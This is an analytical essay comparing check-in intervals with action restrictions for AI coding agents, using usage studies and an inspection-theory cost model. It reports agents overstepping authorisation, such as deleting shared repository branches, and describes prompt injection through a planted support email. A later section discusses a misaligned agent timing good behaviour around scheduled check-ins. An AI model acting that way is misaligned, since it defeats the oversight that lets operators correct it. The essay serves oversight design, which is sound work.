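# Limiting how long AI agents run unchecked versus limiting what they may do

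## The two limits and how they are used today

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. It calls a tool, such as a command line, a file editor or an email account, reads the result, and chooses the next call, until it finishes or someone stops it. The people who deploy an agent have two broad ways to keep it from doing damage. They can stop it more often so that a reviewer looks at its work, or they can allow it fewer kinds of action. Stopping it more often slows it down, because it does no work while it waits for a reviewer. Allowing it fewer kinds of action rules out some useful work, such as repairing a server it has no access to.

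Suppose a software company gives a coding agent access to its code repository and to the servers that run its product. An engineer asks the agent to find out why some customers receive the same invoice twice and to fix the fault. The agent might read forty files, run the tests, query the customer database, edit the billing code and put the new version live. Its *action space* is the set of actions it is technically able to take in this deployment, whether or not the task calls for them. For example, if its credentials let it delete the customer database, that action is in its action space.

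A *check-in* is a point at which a person or a separate reviewer examines the agent's work and can stop it. The *unattended interval* is the time, or the number of actions, between two check-ins. If the engineer checks in every half hour and the agent takes four actions a minute, the interval is thirty minutes or 120 actions. If a company sets the interval in minutes, each upgrade to a faster model allows more actions between check-ins.

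The company can change either limit without changing the other. It could withhold the credential for deploying code and let the agent run all night, or it could leave full access in place and have the engineer check every five minutes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities and the environment it works in. Its five levels describe the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An agent whose user is an observer could have access to every server or to none.

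*Usefulness lost* is the share of the agent's valuable work that a safety measure delays or prevents. Roughly, check-ins delay work and restrictions prevent it. The harm weighed against this loss depends a good deal on whether anyone can reverse it. The engineer can restore a bad edit from the repository's history in a minute. An email to ten thousand customers is an *irreversible action*, one whose effects nobody can undo without unreasonable expense or effort once it has run.

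### Approval prompts and scheduled check-ins

An *approval prompt* is a check-in that a particular action triggers before it runs. When the agent proposes to put the new billing code live, for example, the engineer sees a message and clicks yes or no. Approval prompts belong partly to both limits. Someone has to decide in advance which kinds of action will trigger a prompt, just as someone has to decide which kinds to forbid. But the prompt itself forbids nothing, so if the engineer clicks yes without reading, the agent can take the action just as it could without the prompt.

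A scheduled check-in happens after a set number of minutes or actions, whatever the agent is doing. It can catch problems that no single action would reveal, such as thirty small edits that each look harmless but together break the billing system. It is a poor defence against one bad command, because on average half an interval will pass before anyone looks. An approval prompt is worse at catching cumulative problems, but it can stop an irreversible action before it happens, provided someone put that action on the list of those that need approval.

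Approval prompts also determine, as a side effect, how long an agent runs unattended. An agent that needs approval for every command takes one action at a time, while one that needs it only for live deployments may work for hours between prompts. Experienced users ask for something slightly different from both. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable oversight for coding agents, includes a small survey of 21 users, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up. In the invoice example, a milestone might be when the agent has a diagnosis but has not yet edited anything.

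### OpenAI's 2023 white paper

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, already paired the two limits. It says that deployers should bar agents from some actions entirely, such as controlling weapons, and that they can also make agents "time out" at intervals until a person reviews and reauthorises them. The time-outs guard against agents running unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. The paper adds that deployers must balance the benefit of both measures against the capability and utility they take away.

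In the white paper, Shavit and colleagues described approval prompts as the standard way to handle decisions too important to delegate, such as a large, irreversible payment. They noted that a user who must approve many actions has to approve each one quickly, and may lack the context to understand what it will do. For less important actions, they suggested a lighter check, a ledger of everything the agent has done. They said that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval in advance, so in effect reversibility helps decide which check an action gets.

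They also noted that stopping an agent carries risks. An agent halted after sending two invitations for a five-person meeting leaves the meeting only partly arranged. Similarly, the coding agent could time out halfway through changing the structure of a database. As for limiting what agents may do, they warned that hard-coded restrictions may become less effective as agents grow more capable.

The white paper leaves open how to strike the balance. Its unanswered questions include which interactions should need human approval, given how reliable a model is at the task, and how to keep people from approving requests without properly reviewing them. It has no data on either question, which is understandable, since it describes GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as able to complete only a limited range of real-world tasks.

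### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

How much a limit helps depends partly on why the agent would do something harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering article about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons.

An *overeager action* is meant to serve the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. The coding agent takes one when it deletes a colleague's half-finished work because it is in the way. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such episodes, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared repository, and another in which an agent tried to change the structure of a live production database. Overeager actions are hard to detect because they involve no hostile reasoning and look like ordinary problem-solving.

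*Honest mistakes* are errors about what an action will affect. For example, an agent empties a real database because it thinks the database is a test copy. It would have had the authority to do so if its belief had been true, unlike the overeager agent in the previous paragraph, which knew whose work it was deleting and had no authority to delete it.

In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, hoping to redirect it. A complaint in the company's support inbox might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to send the customer list to an outside address.

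The last source is a *misaligned model*, one that pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tested every model it released for misalignment.

Anthropic's article concludes that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. That holds for restrictions, which work regardless of motive. An agent with no credential for the customer database cannot empty it through zeal, error or malice. How well scheduled check-ins work depends more on the cause. A reviewer can notice a misunderstanding that unfolds over an hour of edits, but an injected instruction can cause harm in one action, minutes after the last check and long before the next. A misaligned model might behave well whenever it expects somebody to look.

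### How companies limit the agents they deploy

The best picture of agents in ordinary business use comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. Sixty of those 86 reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these systems, 68% took fewer than 10 steps and 47% took fewer than five. Research prototypes in the same survey ran considerably longer.

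The action spaces were narrow too. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the agent followed a workflow that its builders had laid out beforehand. One system that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step but cannot change the order. Another system diagnoses faults in live software and writes reports for engineers, with read-only access. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only inside a *sandbox*, an enforced boundary on the files, network addresses and credentials that the agent's commands can reach.

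These teams told the researchers that they deliberately gave up capability in exchange for control and reliability. They may have lost less by doing so than teams in other settings would, because a pause for review does little harm when nobody is waiting. Two thirds of the survey respondents who answered a question about speed said their users could wait minutes or longer for a result, and 15 of the 20 systems covered in the interviews could run in the background.

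We cannot tell from the study which limit was responsible for the reliability, since most teams applied both at once. The study also sampled agents that had reached deployment, so it would miss a team that set loose limits on its agent and abandoned the project. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were concentrated in the Americas and that the survey leaned towards their own professional networks. They caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

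### What Anthropic's usage records show

Coding agents work under looser limits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's API, which other firms use to build on its models. For Claude Code, the researchers measured the length of each *turn*, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

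The length of a turn is only a rough measure of the unattended interval. If the user approves each command, a ten-minute turn contains many check-ins, and the unattended intervals are much shorter than the turn. The interval can also be longer than a turn, because a user may glance at the last line and type the next request without examining the work.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Some of the shift may be due to the product's default setting, which at the time required new users to approve every action.

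The agent also started some check-ins itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These stops take little time and often come at useful points, but they depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, which it fails to do when it makes an honest mistake.

For the API the researchers had a model classify nearly a million individual *tool calls*, single uses of a tool by an agent. They found that:

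- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval;
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way;
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The first figure combines the two limits, so it doesn't show how many deployments rely on each. The second is an upper bound, because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

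The third figure needs some care because it is a rate per call, and agents make many calls. If irreversible calls occurred at random, a run of *n* calls would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.992ⁿ, which is about 8% for ten calls and 55% for a hundred. They surely do not occur at random, since an agent that answers customers' emails will take such actions all day and one that tidies code may never take any. Most irreversible actions are also harmless. Even so, the chance that a run includes an irreversible call depends on the length of the run as much as on the rate.

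Anthropic lists further limitations of its analysis. The data cover only one company's models. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to agents that make many calls. The classifier could not distinguish real work from security tests, and several of the riskiest-looking clusters were probably tests. It also could not detect whether a customer had people reviewing the output later.

The article also argues that there is an "overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of the evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The estimate comes from a test setting where failure has no consequences. A company might reasonably want better odds before it lets an agent work unsupervised on its servers.

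### Newer figures

Both studies describe 2025 and the first weeks of 2026, and practice has changed since, most clearly in who does the reviewing. In August 2026 Anthropic made an *automated reviewer*, a separate AI model that approves or blocks proposed actions in place of a person, the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off altogether. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. The approval rates from February therefore describe a default that most subscribers no longer have. It is now also necessary to specify whether an interval measures time without a person looking or time without any review,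 since an agent may go hours without the first and only seconds without the second.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures the length of runs in actions, which are more useful than minutes for estimating risk. Across about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, each user message set off around ten actions on average. The average was above 100 in about 2% of sessions and above 500 in one session in 2,300. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so the agent chose most of the individual commands, which carry much of the danger. The study excludes automated use with no person in the conversation, which makes up a substantial share of activity and presumably has the longest runs.

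OpenAI's records show a more extreme version of the same pattern. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one day in June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had its coding agent, Codex, running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only because several agents run at once. These figures are total running times and don't directly measure how long agents run between check-ins. But nearly 29% of OpenAI's users managed five or more agents simultaneously at some point in a week, and a person with five agents can give each, on average, at most a fifth of their attention. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of users never ran two at once.

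Action spaces have widened over the same period. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. Some tools only read or analyse, while "action" tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage over the 16 months to February 2026. The data cover only public tools, and most of the action tools served medium-stakes work such as file editing.

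The most recent evidence on how people combine the limits is a survey of 203 developers from August and September 2026 (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these developers, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted what the agent could access, and 57% watched its output and intervened when needed. The sample is not representative, because the researchers recruited through social media and a paid panel, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless and automated responses.

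Two results from Wu and colleagues bear on whether anyone is yet trading one limit against the other. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between activities, such as testing, planning or security, explained 2.1%. The second figure would probably be larger if developers were matching the limits to the danger of the task, though the kind of activity is a crude measure of danger. Wu and colleagues also tested whether people who gave their agents more autonomy compensated with more safeguards, and found no significant association in any of 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard.

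## A simple model of what each limit buys and costs

The two limits are hard to weigh against each other by intuition because they prevent different kinds of harm and reduce the work agents get done in different ways. A small model can express both the harm and the lost work in dollars per hour. The numbers used here are invented, and a company would have to substitute its own, but several of the results hold whatever the numbers are.

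In this model, problems with the coding agent from the invoice example start at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per hour. A problem could be an overeager action, an honest mistake, a prompt injection or the act of a misaligned model. A share *q* of problems causes an immediate, irreversible loss of *L* dollars each, as when the agent emails the wrong ten thousand customers. Each of the remaining share, 1 − *q*, does damage at a rate of *g* dollars per hour until somebody stops it. For example, the agent might deploy faulty billing code that sends wrong invoices to more customers every hour.

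A real problem can cause both immediate and growing harm. Deleting a database destroys data at once and starts an outage that does more harm the longer it lasts. In the model, this can count as one problem of each kind.

Check-ins happen every *T* hours, so *T* is the unattended interval. Each check-in catches an ongoing problem with probability *d*, independently of earlier check-ins. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a reviewer who accepted a wrong diagnosis at one check-in will probably accept it again at the next.

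### How long an ongoing problem lasts

A problem begins at a random moment between two check-ins, so on average the next check-in is *T*/2 hours away. If the reviewer misses the problem, it runs for another full interval, and then perhaps another. It takes 1/*d* check-ins on average to catch it, and all but the last of these are misses, so the average number of misses is 1/*d* − 1. Each miss adds *T* hours. The mean time to detection is therefore

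*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

The average problem lasts half an interval if check-ins are perfect, one and a half intervals if each check-in catches half of ongoing problems, and nine and a half if each catches a tenth. Better check-ins can therefore help as much as more frequent ones. If *d* is 0.1, doubling the number of check-ins shortens the average problem slightly less than raising *d* to 0.2 does.

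Ongoing problems start at a rate of λ(1 − *q*) per hour, and each costs *g* for every hour it lasts. Adding the irreversible losses gives the expected loss per hour:

λ[*qL* + (1 − *q*)*gT*(1/*d* − 1/2)].

The interval *T* has no effect on λ*qL*, the irreversible part. A company that checks every five minutes loses as much to misdirected emails as one that checks every day, because the emails go out before anyone looks. Only an approval prompt can reduce this part.

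### What the limits cost, and the best interval

Each check-in stops the agent for *c* hours, so check-ins use up about *c*/*T* of its working time. If the agent's work is worth *V* dollars per hour, that costs *Vc*/*T*. A restriction removes part of the expected loss but blocks a share *b* of the work, which costs *Vb*. Both costs are losses of usefulness, so they are directly comparable. AI control researchers, who look for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, also weigh safety measures against their effect on usefulness.

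Two of these amounts depend on the interval, and their sum is

λ(1 − *q*)*gT*(1/*d* − 1/2) + *Vc*/*T*.

Ongoing damage grows in proportion to *T*, while the cost of checking shrinks as *T* grows. Setting the derivative with respect to *T* to zero gives the best interval:

*T*\* = √( *Vc* / [λ(1 − *q*)*g*(1/*d* − 1/2)] ).

At this interval the company loses exactly as much to checking as to ongoing damage. Because of the square root, the best interval changes slowly. If problems become four times as common, the company should check twice as often. The square root also limits the effect of mistakes. A company that underestimates *g* by a factor of four will set its interval twice as long as it should, but its combined loss will be only 25% above the minimum.

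Check-ins probably take longer when there is more to review. Suppose each takes a fixed time, which the reviewer needs to put other work aside and remember what the agent was doing, plus some extra minutes for every hour of agent work. The extra minutes take the same share of the working day however the company spaces its check-ins, so they drop out of the derivative and only the fixed time affects the best interval.

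The formula comes from the theory of industrial inspection. In 1963 Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out when to inspect equipment whose failures stay hidden until somebody looks, and Barlow and Proschan returned to the problem in a 1965 book on reliability. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's 2005 textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, reviews their results and uses the example of a hospital's standby generator, which may break while idle without anyone knowing until the next inspection or power cut. If an inspection costs *c*₁, a hidden failure costs *c*₂ per hour and the average time to failure is μ, the best interval is approximately √(2*c*₁μ/*c*₂). This is the formula for *T*\* with perfect check-ins (*d* = 1). The chapter notes that the classic rule for how often to reorder stock has the same form.

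Computer engineers derived the same square root from a different problem. A long calculation on a supercomputer saves its state periodically, so a crash destroys only the work done since the last save. The interval that loses the least time is √(2*T*<sub>f</sub>*T*<sub>s</sub>), where *T*<sub>f</sub> is the average time between failures and *T*<sub>s</sub> is the time a save takes. Young published this standard result in 1974, and Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) give a short derivation in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that at the best interval, the overhead of saving equals the expected time lost to errors.

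There is now some evidence that the rule works for AI agents. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a version for language-model agents whose errors force them to redo work. They used it to forecast the cheapest interval between checks for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and the forecasts were correct on separate data at every price of checking they tried. A program judged whether each segment of work was correct, and the only harm was repeated work. The result is therefore better evidence for the shape of the formula than for its use where humans review the work and errors cause real damage.

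A check-in can also save work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models an agent carrying out a long computer task and counts only the user's time as a loss. A user who finds a mistake late has to trace it back to where it started, explain the correction, and wait while the agent redoes every later step. In an experiment with 48 participants and simulated agents, check-ins placed by the model cut the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. In the dollar model this benefit belongs in *g*, because an agent that builds on a mistake wastes its own work as well as doing damage. The gain would presumably be smaller for an agent that made fewer mistakes.

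### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the company's figures are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Problems per hour | 0.02 (one every 50 hours) |
| *q* | Share that are immediate and irreversible | 0.3 |
| *L* | Loss from an irreversible problem | $5,000 |
| *g* | Loss per hour from an ongoing problem | $500 |
| *d* | Chance that a check-in catches an ongoing problem | 0.5 |
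| *T* | Unattended interval | 1 hour |
| *c* | Length of a check-in | 0.05 hours (3 minutes) |
| *V* | Value of the agent's work per hour | $100 |

Irreversible problems cost 0.02 × 0.3 × $5,000 = $30 an hour on average. Ongoing problems cost 0.02 × 0.7 × $500 × 1.5 = $10.50 an hour. The check-ins take up 5% of the agent's time, which is worth $5 an hour.

If the company halves the check-in interval to 30 minutes, the ongoing loss also halves, which saves $5.25 an hour. Check-ins then take 10% of the agent's time instead of 5%. The company could instead keep the interval as it is and remove the agent's permission to send bulk email and delete data. Suppose this blocks 4% of the agent's work and prevents 80% of the irreversible loss, which saves $24 an hour.

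The result depends heavily on *q*. If *q* is zero and nothing else changes, every problem is an ongoing one, and together they cost $15 an hour. Halving the interval then saves $7.50 an hour, while the restriction saves nothing because the losses it guards against no longer occur.

| Change | Harm prevented per hour | Work lost | Harm prevented per point of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the interval, *q* = 0.3 | $5.25 | 5 points | $1.05 |
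| Add the restriction, *q* = 0.3 | $24.00 | 4 points | $6.00 |
| Halve the interval, *q* = 0 | $7.50 | 5 points | $1.50 |
| Add the restriction, *q* = 0 | $0 | 4 points | $0 |

A point of the agent's work is worth $1 an hour, so a measure pays for itself if it prevents more than $1 of harm per point. With *q* at 0.3, halving the interval barely does. Even the best interval, about 41 minutes, leaves the company only $1 an hour better off than it was with hourly check-ins, while the restriction leaves it $20 better off.

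In this example, the restriction prevents more harm per point of work than the shorter interval does as long as *q*, the share of problems that are irreversible, is above about 7%. The restriction could also be much less effective than assumed. With *q* at 0.3, it would match the shorter interval even if it removed only 14% of the irreversible loss.

The starting interval makes a bigger difference. Halving it prevents an amount of harm per point of work that is proportional to the square of *T*, because long intervals allow more damage and the extra check-ins take a smaller share of the time. If the agent runs for eight hours between check-ins, ongoing problems cost $84 an hour. Cutting the interval to four hours saves $42 an hour for less than one point of work, or about $67 per point, which is eleven times what the restriction saves per point. The two are equal when the starting interval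 is about 2.4 hours. With these figures, a company that leaves its agent alone all night should add a check-in before it removes any permissions, and one that already checks every hour should remove permissions first.

### Adding an approval prompt

Let *a* be the *catch rate* of an approval prompt, meaning the share of dangerous actions that it stops, and let *r* be the share of irreversible loss that a restriction has already removed. The expected loss per hour becomes

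λ[(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)*qL* + (1 − *q*)*gT*(1/*d* − 1/2)].

Suppose the company has no restriction, and the prompt appears before every bulk email and deletion. It comes up twice an hour, the agent waits one minute each time, and the person catches 60% of the dangerous requests. This saves $18 an hour and loses 3.3 points of work. The saving is $5.40 per point, nearly as much per point as with the restriction. The agent would lose more work if the person was slow to answer, or if the prompt had a high *false-block rate*, the share of harmless actions that a check stops.

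But the two measures overlap. Once the restriction is in place, only $6 an hour of irreversible loss remains, so the same prompt saves $3.60, which barely covers its cost. In practice the prompt would also appear less often, because the agent could no longer attempt many of the actions that trigger it. A company might still prefer the prompt to the restriction if the blocked 4% of work included something essential, such as sending the monthly invoices.

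The catch rate, *a*, is the hardest number here to estimate. The high approval rate that Anthropic found for permission prompts is not a measure of it, because nearly all of the approved requests may have been harmless. Measuring *a* requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

### Why tighter restrictions lengthen the best interval

Restrictions also change how often the company should check. The denominator of the formula for *T*\* contains the rate at which ongoing problems start and the damage they do per hour. If a restriction lowers either one, each check-in prevents less harm, so it makes sense to check less often.

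Suppose the company lets the agent release new code to only a quarter of its customers until somebody has reviewed it. Faulty billing code now does a quarter of the damage per hour, so *g* falls from $500 to $125. The best interval between check-ins doubles, from 41 minutes to 83, and the combined cost of check-ins and ongoing damage halves, from about $14.50 an hour to $7.25. Having fewer interruptions makes up for some of the work that the restriction blocks.

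This does not happen with every restriction. The ban on bulk email and deletion does not change the best interval, because it affects only irreversible losses, and these do not appear in the formula. A restriction that makes actions reversible can shorten the interval. Suppose the company changes the delete command so that it moves files to a recoverable folder, and that this and similar changes turn 80% of the irreversible problems into ongoing ones. At hourly check-ins, the irreversible loss falls from $30 an hour to $6, and the ongoing loss rises from $10.50 to $14.10. The company is much better off, but there are now more ongoing problems for check-ins to catch, so the best interval falls to about 36 minutes.

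### The reviewer's time

So far *V* has covered only the agent's time. If a check-in also uses *c* hours of an engineer's time, worth *W* dollars an hour, (*V* + *W*)*c* replaces *Vc* in the formula. With an engineer at $150 an hour, the best interval rises from 41 minutes to 65. As agents get cheaper, the engineer's time becomes a larger share of the cost.

Robotics researchers have studied supervision from this side. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define a robot's *neglect tolerance* as the time it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The share of a person's time that the robot demands is then

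interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect tolerance),

where interaction effort is roughly the time each intervention takes. This corresponds to *c*/(*c* + *T*), the exact version of the *c*/*T* used above. The inverse of the share is an estimate of how many robots one person can run at once, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance to work out that maximum. By this formula an engineer who spends three minutes an hour on each coding agent could look after 21 of them.

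In practice the number would be lower. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. They also note that an operator can lengthen a robot's neglect tolerance by slowing it down, but with no real benefit, since the robot takes longer to reach its target as well as the next obstacle. The same applies to a company that runs its agent at half speed to halve the number of check-ins per hour.

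Unlike neglect tolerance, *T*\* has to depend on *g* as well as on when the agent stops being productive. The simplest robot in their paper stops when it reaches a tree and waits for help, so neglecting it only wastes time. But an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working and do damage.

### When the rates are not constant

The model assumes *d* stays the same however often people check. If reviewers get tired, *d* will fall as *T* shrinks. In the worked example, halving the interval would save nothing if it made the reviewer careless enough for *d* to drop from 0.5 to 0.29. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a related case in which a reviewer approves or rejects individual actions and becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. When reliability began to drop after 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw every action.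 The best setting sent the reviewer 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, and no human reviewers took part.

The rate λ may also rise while the agent works unattended, perhaps because early mistakes mislead it later, and fall back at each check-in. Shorter intervals would then prevent some problems from starting, including irreversible ones. If λ begins at 0.02 after each check-in and rises by 0.02 for every further hour, halving the interval from one hour saves $16.25 an hour, three times as much as before, and the best interval drops from 41 minutes to about 25. The restriction also prevents more harm than before, because there is more irreversible loss for it to remove. It still prevents more harm per point of work than the shorter interval does ($9.00 against $3.25), but its advantage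 shrinks from nearly six times to less than three.

This assumes that a check-in resets the agent, which will not be true if the reviewer misses the mistake that is misleading it. If the risk keeps rising through the run regardless of check-ins, they should get closer together instead of being evenly spaced. Inspection theory covers this case, since machines wear out whether or not anyone inspects them. In one example in *Inspection Policies*, a machine has an average life of a little under 450 time units. The first inspection comes after 206 units, the second 102 units later, and the tenth 53 units after the ninth. An agent on a long task might similarly run for an hour before its first check-in and then for half an hour before the next.

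Problems may also come in clusters. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) let λ jump after each incident and then decay. This fitted two sets of agent records better than a rate unaffected by earlier incidents. If this is right, the time since the last visible error is a better guide to when to check than the time since the last check-in. In their simulations, a learned policy that switched control between the person and the agent in response to incidents did better than leaving either in charge throughout. However, the policy only works if incidents are detected promptly, and the model does not cover detection delays. Yan and colleagues regard permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence, with adaptive supervision for the risks that remain.

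### When the agent evades check-ins

Unlike a generator, a misaligned agent might know when a scheduled check-in is coming and could behave well just before it. That would lower *d*. If *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, ongoing problems cost $66.50 an hour with hourly check-ins. The best interval under the formula would then be 16 minutes, but checking that often would waste time if the agent could foresee those check-ins too.

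Tax inspectors face the same difficulty. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, considers a trader who stops declaring income whenever no inspection is due. A trader who knew the date in advance would start declaring again just beforehand, so the inspector has to come at random. When inspections arrive completely at random, the average wait for the next one rises from half an interval to a full average interval, because a problem is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. With check-ins that catch an ongoing problem with probability *d*, the mean time to detection rises from *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) to *T*/*d*. For the coding agent, it rises from 1.5 hours to two, and the ongoing loss rises from $10.50 an hour to $14. The extra $3.50 an hour is small if the alternative is a *d* of 0.1, but a company that worries only about honest mistakes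 has no reason to pay it.

Random timing does not help if the evidence disappears. Viscolani mentions sales without a receipt in Italy, which an inspector could detect only as they happened. A check-in on an agent is more useful than such an inspection if the reviewer can read a complete record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. Restrictions avoid the problem because they do not rely on *d*.

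### When one loss is catastrophic

Expected dollars per hour are a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the company. Suppose one problem in a thousand is of this kind and would cost $10 million. It would happen at a rate of 0.00002 per hour, for an average loss of $200 an hour, twice the value of the agent's work. But the company will either avoid this loss or go bankrupt, so it should also consider its chance of surviving the year. That chance is about 84% with one agent running continuously and 17% with ten. A restriction that removes 80% of the catastrophic risk raises these figures to 97% and 70%. More frequent check-ins don't change them if the loss is immediate.

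*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds a theory on survival chances of this kind. At each step, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent has to maximise the product of the payoffs over the whole run, so one bad step can ruin the run however well the agent acts later. In the model's terms, asking the mentor is like an approval prompt that the agent triggers itself.

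Their main negative result is that, in general, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, so that advice about one is no use in another. An agent that rarely asks must guess in most regions. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but the risks compound over a long run, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero.

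The positive result needs two further assumptions. An action the mentor considers safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, and the mentor's way of choosing actions must be simple enough to learn by standard methods in a setting without catastrophes. The agent can then limit its questions to unfamiliar situations. As the run gets longer, both the share of steps on which it asks and the extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero.

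The decline can be extremely slow, though. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation and the run has *N* steps, the upper bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as *N* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), ignoring constants and logarithms. Making a run a million times longer cuts this bound to a tenth of its earlier value when *n* = 1, but only to about 70% when *n* = 10, and a coding agent's situation surely takes more than ten numbers to describe. A real agent might manage with fewer questions than the bound allows, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

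*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents that must also do useful work. Under similar assumptions, an agent can come close to the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often. Without help, no agent can tell which of two untried actions leads to permanent reward and which to permanent ruin. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, or that the agent already knows something about what is safe, in some cases exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. Where a company has that last kind of knowledge, it can use a restriction to forbid those actions and rely on the mentor only for dangers that nobody thought to list.

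## What human check-ins catch

The theorems about asking for help assume a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, and an engineer clicking through approval prompts is less reliable. The billing example assumes that a person catches 60% of dangerous requests at a prompt and that a check-in catches half of ongoing problems, but neither figure came from data. Experiments have now measured some catch rates for prompts, which range from about 5% to about 60% depending on what the reviewer sees, how many prompts came before, and probably how often something is wrong.

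### What a reviewer sees and can still prevent

An approval prompt can stop even an irreversible action, but it tends to show the reviewer very little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line. The command often doesn't reveal what it will do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the same command in two projects, and it is harmless in one and harmful in the other. The command runs instructions stored in the project's files, which the prompt leaves out, so even a careful reviewer cannot tell the two cases apart.

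Prompts also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that even with a full log, a reviewer will find this harm only if they are willing to piece the steps together.

A plan review happens before the agent edits anything. In the "plan mode" of Claude Code or Codex, the agent reads the code and describes the changes it intends to make. The reviewer can still prevent all of them, and correcting a misunderstanding at this stage loses only the time spent planning. But agents do not always follow their plans, and a plan may rest on a false assumption that the reviewer has no way to spot. One of ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) described a plan that depended on a network connection that another team's rules made impossible. The rule was deep in that team's wiki.

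Six of the ten told Felder and colleagues that they skimmed plans, capped the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then inspected the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later or undo it. That is reasonable for code in a repository but much less so for a plan that includes emailing customers.

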